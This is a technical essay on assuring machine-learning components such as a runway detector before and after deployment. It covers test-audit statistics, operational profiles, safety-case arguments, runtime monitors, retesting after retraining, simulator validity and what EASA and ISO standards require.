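A search for failures can stop at any point, because nobody needs to treat its tests as a random sample, but the tester should fix the size of an audit in advance. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 random tests if none fail and about 4,740 if one does. For a target of one in a million, it takes about three million tests without a failure, which is too many for most simulators and certainly for test flights.

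Planning 2,995 tests and extending the audit to 4,740 if exactly one fails gives a bad component two chances to pass, although each rule is sound alone. A component with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The tester can prevent this by dividing the 5% between the two planned checks. Allowing 2.5% for the first check raises the number of tests it needs to about 3,690.

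A Bayesian estimate such as CUBICS can take in results one at a time without a planned number of observations, but it depends on a starting assumption. For fog at dawn or dusk, changing the assumed success rate from 10% to 90% moved the estimate from 22% to 28%. On clear days, with thousands of observations, the same change made almost no difference. One way to decide when a situation has enough data is to keep collecting it until every reasonable starting assumption leads to the same decision.

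### When the operational profile is wrong

In the example with two regions, suppose the rare region turns out to make up 20% of use instead of 10%. The combined bound rises from 1.1% to 2.1%, although neither the component nor the tests have changed. Moving a share $\delta$ of use from region A to region B changes the failure probability by

$$\delta\,(\lambda_B - \lambda_A),$$

so a wrong profile does the most harm when the component is much better in some regions than in others.

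Many datasets represent the profile poorly. Dong and colleagues point out that developers usually collect training data balanced across classes so that the component learns every class well, but some classes may be rare in use. They suggest reweighting the data using expert knowledge or records from similar products, and updating the profile during operation.

Because each region has its own estimate, a tester who is unsure of the profile can recompute the sum for several plausible profiles and report the highest result without running new tests. This doesn't correct for changes inside a region. If most of the foggy tests used light fog and the winter brings dense fog, the failure rate for fog is out of date. A profile that gives a condition zero probability is worse, because it drops every failure found there from the sum. The tester should look at those failures individually before accepting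 that the condition will never occur.

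## Using the map in a safety argument before deployment

A coverage map and a failure probability both rest on assumptions, such as that the simulator is realistic and the operational profile is accurate. Before deployment, the system's developers have to state these assumptions and explain why the results are good enough. They usually do this in an assurance case, which is called a safety case if it deals only with safety.

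### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and an argument. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the detector misses the runway in at most 1% of daylight approaches". Evidence includes test results, proofs and expert reviews, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a safety claim only makes sense for a particular system in a particular environment. The same runway detector might be safe as an aid to a pilot but unsafe as an aircraft's only guide to the runway.

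Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, using a standard set of symbols called Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim sits at the top and splits into narrower claims until a piece of evidence can support each one directly. Assumptions have their own boxes, so a reviewer can see and object to them. *Model-Based Design for CPS with Learning-Enabled Components* (Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2019) describes a toolchain in which each piece of evidence in the tree can link to the stored test data behind it.

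With a map, the claim that the detector is reliable enough across its operational design domain (ODD) can be split into a narrower claim for each region, plus a claim that the regions together make up the ODD. The claim for a region labelled reliable rests on the tests run there. An unreliable region needs a different kind of claim, for example that the aircraft doesn't depend on the detector there. An unknown region supports no claim, which leaves a visible gap in the argument tree.

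### An argument for one region

The table sets out an invented argument for one region of a runway detector's ODD.

| Part | Content | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | From 1 to 2 nautical miles out, on a glide slope of 2.5 to 3.5 degrees in clear daylight, the detector misses the runway in at most 1% of approaches | A higher miss rate in new random tests or in service |
| Main evidence | The final version passed all 300 simulated approaches drawn at random from the operational profile for this region, so the 95% upper bound is 1% | Grading errors, or signs that testers had left out difficult approaches |
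| Supporting evidence | An active search ran 80 more tests where failure seemed most likely and found none | Another search that finds a cluster of failures |
| Assumption about the simulator | An approach that passes in the simulator would also pass in flight | Real approaches that fail although their simulated copies pass |
| Assumption about the profile | Real approaches are spread over the region as the profile predicts | Flight records that show a different spread |
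| Assumption about the parameters | No unlisted condition makes much difference | An unlisted condition, such as low sun, in which failures concentrate |
| Assumption about the version | The tested detector is the one that will fly | Retraining, or conversion to different hardware |

The 80 targeted tests make it less likely that the region contains a cluster of failures that the random tests missed. They don't improve the 1% bound, because they aren't a random sample.

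One failure doesn't necessarily defeat the claim, which allows a failure rate of up to 1%. If one of the 300 random tests failed, the upper bound on that rate would rise to about 1.6%, and the tests would no longer be enough to support the claim. If a later search finds the failure instead, the testers have to work out how common the failing condition is.

The claim can also be true of a detector that is dangerous in some conditions. Suppose low sun occurs in 0.5% of these approaches and the detector always fails in it. The 300 random tests would miss the problem about 22% of the time, and the claim would still be true because 0.5% is less than 1%. At an airport whose runway faces the setting sun, the detector would fail on many more landings.

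### Deciding what to do about a region

Developers can respond to a bad region by retraining, narrowing the ODD, adding a fallback, or setting a runtime monitor to warn there. The invented detector from earlier fails on 60% of images taken in low sun. If 2% of landings take place in low sun, they contribute 1.2 percentage points to the overall failure probability.

Collecting data and retraining makes sense if the detector fails because it has seen too few low-sun images, but it won't help if the sun blinds the camera. For an empty region, it is better to run tests first, since the component may already work there.

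Narrowing the ODD to exclude low sun removes the whole 1.2 points but also excludes 2% of landings. The new limit must be one that a pilot or an instrument can recognise in time, and it should make physical sense. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) used decision trees to learn such limits from simulated runs of a self-parking car. The published rules contradict each other. In certain light, a car doing 60 km/h in light rain matches one rule that puts it outside the ODD and another that puts it inside. In heavier rain, the rules allow a fast car to operate when visibility is below about 2.6 km but not when it is better. An engineer should treat limits learned this way as suggestions to check.

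With a fallback, another network, a simpler controller or a human takes over in the bad region. Suppose the fallback fails in 1% of low-sun landings and the system switches to it in 90% of them. The contribution of low sun then falls from 1.2 points to

$$0.02 \times (0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.6) = 0.14\%.$$

Nearly all of this comes from the landings in which the system failed to switch to the fallback, so recognising low sun more reliably would help far more than improving the fallback.

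A runtime monitor triggers a warning or a fallback when some quantity, such as the component's uncertainty, crosses a threshold. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose setting the threshold by testing around known failures and the edges of the verified safe region, to see how the quantity changes as behaviour becomes unsafe. A search along the failure boundary produces such tests. Zheng and colleagues add that the resulting threshold is empirical and carries no formal guarantee. The tests are also unrepresentative, so a team has to reweight them by the operational profile before predicting how often the monitor will trigger.

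Some monitored quantities look reassuring even when the monitor has no useful information. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, compute the probability that a taxiing aircraft is within 2 metres of the centre line. They divide its possible positions into nine intervals, seven of which lie within that limit. When the inputs are unlike the data behind their model, the model gives all nine intervals equal probability, which they consider an advantage. But complete uncertainty then produces a 78% probability (seven in nine) of being within the limit, and an alarm set to sound below 75% would stay silent.

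### What to test again after retraining

Retraining adjusts the weights of the whole network, so it can change the component's behaviour anywhere in the ODD. Training on more low-sun images may fix the low-sun landings but worsen some at dusk. Similarly, training on disturbed images made Dong and colleagues' traffic-sign detector less precise.

After retraining, every label on the old map is out of date because it describes the previous network. The surrogate, the failure probability and any monitor threshold based on the network's uncertainty are also out of date. The list of parameters, the cells, the operational profile and the correct answers for labelled inputs remain valid. Most checks of the simulator also remain valid, unless the new network relies on image details that the old one ignored.

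A reasonable programme of new tests has four parts:

1. Rerun the old failures to see whether the retraining fixed them.
2. Rerun a sample of the old passes, especially those near the old failure boundary.
3. Search for new failures across the whole ODD. The old surrogate can suggest where to start, but its predictions no longer count as evidence.
4. Draw a fresh random audit from the operational profile.

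If the failing images were added to the training data, the network may have memorised them, so passing them proves very little. EASA warns in its guidance on machine learning that going back to change the data or the training may invalidate the test set, in which case the developer needs a new, independent one.

Running both versions on the same random conditions shows whether the new version fails where the old one passed. If this happens in none of 300 conditions, then with 95% confidence it happens in at most 1% of use.

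Retesting a model with 1,000 old tests and a 3,000-test audit takes 200 hours on one simulator at three minutes a run, the run time in NASA's taxiing study. A team that retrains every week will be tempted to test only the region it meant to fix, where it is least likely to find an unexpected problem.

Moving a network to the onboard computer can change it, even without retraining. In an example from Paterson and colleagues, the onboard software stores the network's weights with less precision, so the developers repeat the verification tests on the final hardware. EASA similarly asks for the performance tests to be rerun on the converted model.

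### The simulator as a premise

Most published searches run in simulators, so their results support a claim about the real world only if the simulator is realistic enough. In the safety case, Paterson and colleagues treat the simulator's realism as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

The obvious check is to repeat some simulated tests in reality and compare the results. What matters most is the false pass, a condition in which the component passes in the simulator but fails in reality. If $\phi$ is the share of use in which this happens, then

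$$\lambda_{\text{real}} \le \lambda_{\text{sim}} + \phi.$$

Suppose 3,000 random simulated landings all pass, so $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ is at most 0.1%. The team then flies 60 landings drawn from the same profile, and these all pass too. With 95% confidence, $\phi$ is at most 4.9%, so the bound on the real failure probability is about 5%. The 60 flights alone would have given a bound of 4.9%, so the simulated passes don't improve it unless the team has some other reason to believe the simulator.

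Simulation helps much more when failures are fairly common. A team can estimate the failure rate from a large number of simulated tests, then correct it by the average difference between real and simulated results in a smaller set of matched pairs. If the component fails in 10% of real landings, 200 real flights alone give an estimate with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. If simulated and real results match in 98% of cases, using the same 200 flights to correct the simulated estimate reduces the standard error to about 1.0 point. Parashar and colleagues' proxy correction uses the same arithmetic, and it also helps little when the two sources are weakly correlated.

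A team can also search for the places where simulation and reality differ. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux developed the best-known method, the transferability approach, for evolutionary robotics in 2013. They noticed that controllers that do best in simulation often exploit its errors. Their algorithm tries a few controllers on the physical robot and measures how far the real behaviour departs from the simulated behaviour. It then fits a surrogate model that predicts this difference for untried controllers, and evolves controllers that perform well and have a small predicted difference. About ten physical trials were enough in each of their two experiments, one with a small wheeled robot and one with a four-legged robot.

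Koos and colleagues wanted to avoid conditions where the simulator is wrong, whereas a safety tester wants to test there, particularly where the error could turn a pass into a failure. Suppose a position error above 5 metres counts as a failure. In condition A, the simulated error is 2 metres and the surrogate predicts that reality will differ by up to 2 metres. In condition B, the simulated error is 4.5 metres and the predicted difference is 1 metre. The next flight should test B, because the real error there could reach 5.5 metres. The predicted difference is larger in A, but an error of 4 metres would still be a pass.

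Recent work often leaves the simulator unchecked. Feng and colleagues' tests on a physical humanoid in 2026 were demonstrations without failure rates, and the parking rules described above come entirely from simulated runs. EASA prefers real test data and accepts synthetic data as a supplement, for example at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope. This is sensible, since nobody should fly a dangerous approach just to test a camera, but the most dangerous conditions then depend most on simulation and have the fewest real flights to check it against. A map should therefore show which cells were tested only in simulation.

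### What regulators and standards ask for

EASA's concept paper on machine learning sets numbered objectives for developers and describes the evidence EASA expects to accept for each. The objectives below come from Issue 2, dated March 2024. In June 2026 EASA published a proposed Issue 3, which it says adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement (EASA, 2026). A separate proposal from November 2025 contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency was still working out how to apply the framework to each area of aviation.

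In Objective DM-08, EASA asks the developer to confirm that the ODD and the datasets are appropriate. It expects evidence that includes test data covering the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". In Objective LM-16, EASA asks the developer to confirm that verification of the trained model is complete. It expects both performance results that cover all pairs of ODD parameters and checks across the whole ODD that the model remains stable under small disturbances.

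EASA requires evidence of coverage but does not prescribe how to measure it. It lists several methods, including counting the data points in each cell, and expects a case-by-case judgement that relies heavily on experts. *EASA's MLEAP Final Report*, from a research project on such methods, notes that several areas need further research to find workable ways to comply.

The number of tests needed to satisfy the rule about pairs can vary widely. For the collision avoidance system VerticalCAS, Stefani and colleagues ended up with three parameters, divided into 100, 60 and 32 bins. If LM-16 means all pairs of values, 6,000 well-chosen tests would cover them. With three bins per parameter, nine tests would be enough. The width of the bins therefore matters more than the rule, and the developer has to justify that width.

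AMLAS, described in Paterson and colleagues' paper, is a six-stage method for building a safety case for a learned component. The stages cover the component's role, its safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each has a template for its part of the argument. The paper's running example is a car that must detect stop signs under six varying conditions, such as rain, fog and damage to the sign. Each condition has three or four levels, which makes 1,728 combinations, and the example requires data for every combination that can occur.

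That requirement concerns data in general, and Paterson and colleagues relax it for the final tests. They say that verification data need not be complete or balanced and should over-represent difficult but realistic cases. They consider complete coverage unlikely for most real systems. An active search fits this advice very well, but it fits EASA's expectation less well because it concentrates on regions where the model seems unreliable and tests much of the ODD only lightly.

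The stop sign example also shows how easily a safety requirement can weaken when engineers turn it into a measurable one. The detector must find stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. The developers translate this, together with limits on false alarms and position errors, into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. But a detector that finds only 90% of the signs can score 0.90 if it never raises a false alarm. Paterson and colleagues say developers must show that their threshold satisfies the original requirements, and this one does not.

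Car makers also have ISO 21448, a 2022 standard on hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun dazzling a working camera. It divides driving scenarios into known and safe, known and unsafe, unknown and unsafe, and unknown and safe. Developers have to shrink both unsafe groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. In these terms, an active search turns unknown scenarios into known ones, and a repair turns unsafe ones into safe ones. An "unknown" cell on a map describes a situation that somebody has thought of but not yet tested, while the standard's unknown scenarios also include situations that nobody has thought of.

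ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, including data, testing and the safety argument. Paterson and colleagues list it as guidance that AMLAS has supported.

| Document | Evidence about coverage | Choice of method |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Expects test data to cover the whole ODD and all pairs of parameters | Left to the developer, judged case by case |
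| AMLAS | Requires developers to show that the data are complete enough, but lets the final test data be incomplete | Left to the developer, who must justify it |
| ISO 21448 | Requires an argument that the risk from known and unknown scenarios is acceptable | Left to the developer |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Asks for data and tests suited to the safety requirements | Left to the developer |

None of these documents requires an adaptive search, and none rules one out.

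### How far evidence before deployment can go

People who want demonstrable completeness do so because a regulator has to decide before passengers board. The regulator can check that every cell contains a test, but has to trust the search to accept a claim that it was thorough and found nothing. Stefani and colleagues demand 100% coverage for this reason. EASA's guidance also excludes components that keep learning in service, so the version in use is the one that was tested.

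Theory offers little help in place of tests. EASA asks for a bound on how much worse a model can do in operation than in training, and quotes a classical one:

$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d \ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $d$ measures how flexible the type of model is and $1-\delta$ is the confidence. For a network with a $d$ of one million and ten million examples, the bound is 0.55. A network with no errors in training could then be wrong more than half the time in operation, which is no assurance at all. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for large networks, and mentions bounds based on a large separate test set as an alternative.

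Others hold that in open environments no amount of testing beforehand is enough. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance argue that a fixed safety case can quickly become obsolete because its assumptions stop holding as conditions change. Paterson and colleagues describe, for example, an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer. After it came into use, staff noticed that it could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard the original analysis had missed. A map of the system's accuracy would not have shown this failure, because its makers had not thought to grade for it.

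Supporters of continuing assurance therefore want the evidence to be updated in service. Asaadi and colleagues suggest computing a measure of confidence during each mission and revising the written argument between missions, when people have time to read it. In *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026) go further and let the system change its own controller. For an autonomous ship, they build a grid of situations before deployment, defined by the density of two kinds of vessel and the time to a possible collision. They use simulated tests to estimate the probability of moving from each situation to another or to a failure. In service, the system updates these probabilities. If the updated probabilities break a safety limit, the system treats the worst situations as ones where the ship must stop, and recalculates.

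This restored the safety limits in 14 of 20 simulated cases with unexpected disturbances, while a fixed controller broke them in all 20. But the limits were extremely loose. One only required the probability of a near-catastrophic collision within the next 50 situations to stay below 95%. The calculation also counts no failures after the ship has stopped, which is fair only if the ship can stop safely there. The formal guarantee applies to the model of the ship, so somebody still has to show that the model is right.

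Data collected in service can't replace evidence gathered before deployment, because none of it exists when the first passengers fly. Service data also takes a long time to establish that a failure is rare. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each land four times a day would need about 20 years to complete the three million failure-free landings that support a failure rate of one in a million. Monitors are also limited, because the uncertainty estimates they rely on are often least accurate in unfamiliar conditions.

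The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. The two sides disagree mainly about how much a developer must show before the first use, and the answer ought to depend on the system. VerticalCAS has five inputs with known ranges, so it is reasonable to require a test in every cell. For a car's camera, nobody can list everything that affects the image, and testing everything on a list doesn't show how the model handles conditions missing from it.

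The map remains useful after deployment if each region's claim includes a number that can be checked against operating data. In the example argument, the claim is that the detector fails on at most 1% of approaches in the region. If it misses the runway in five of the first 100 real approaches there, the claim is almost certainly false, because a 1% failure rate would produce five or more misses less than 0.5% of the time. The operator should then stop relying on the detector in that region until engineers find out which assumption was wrong.
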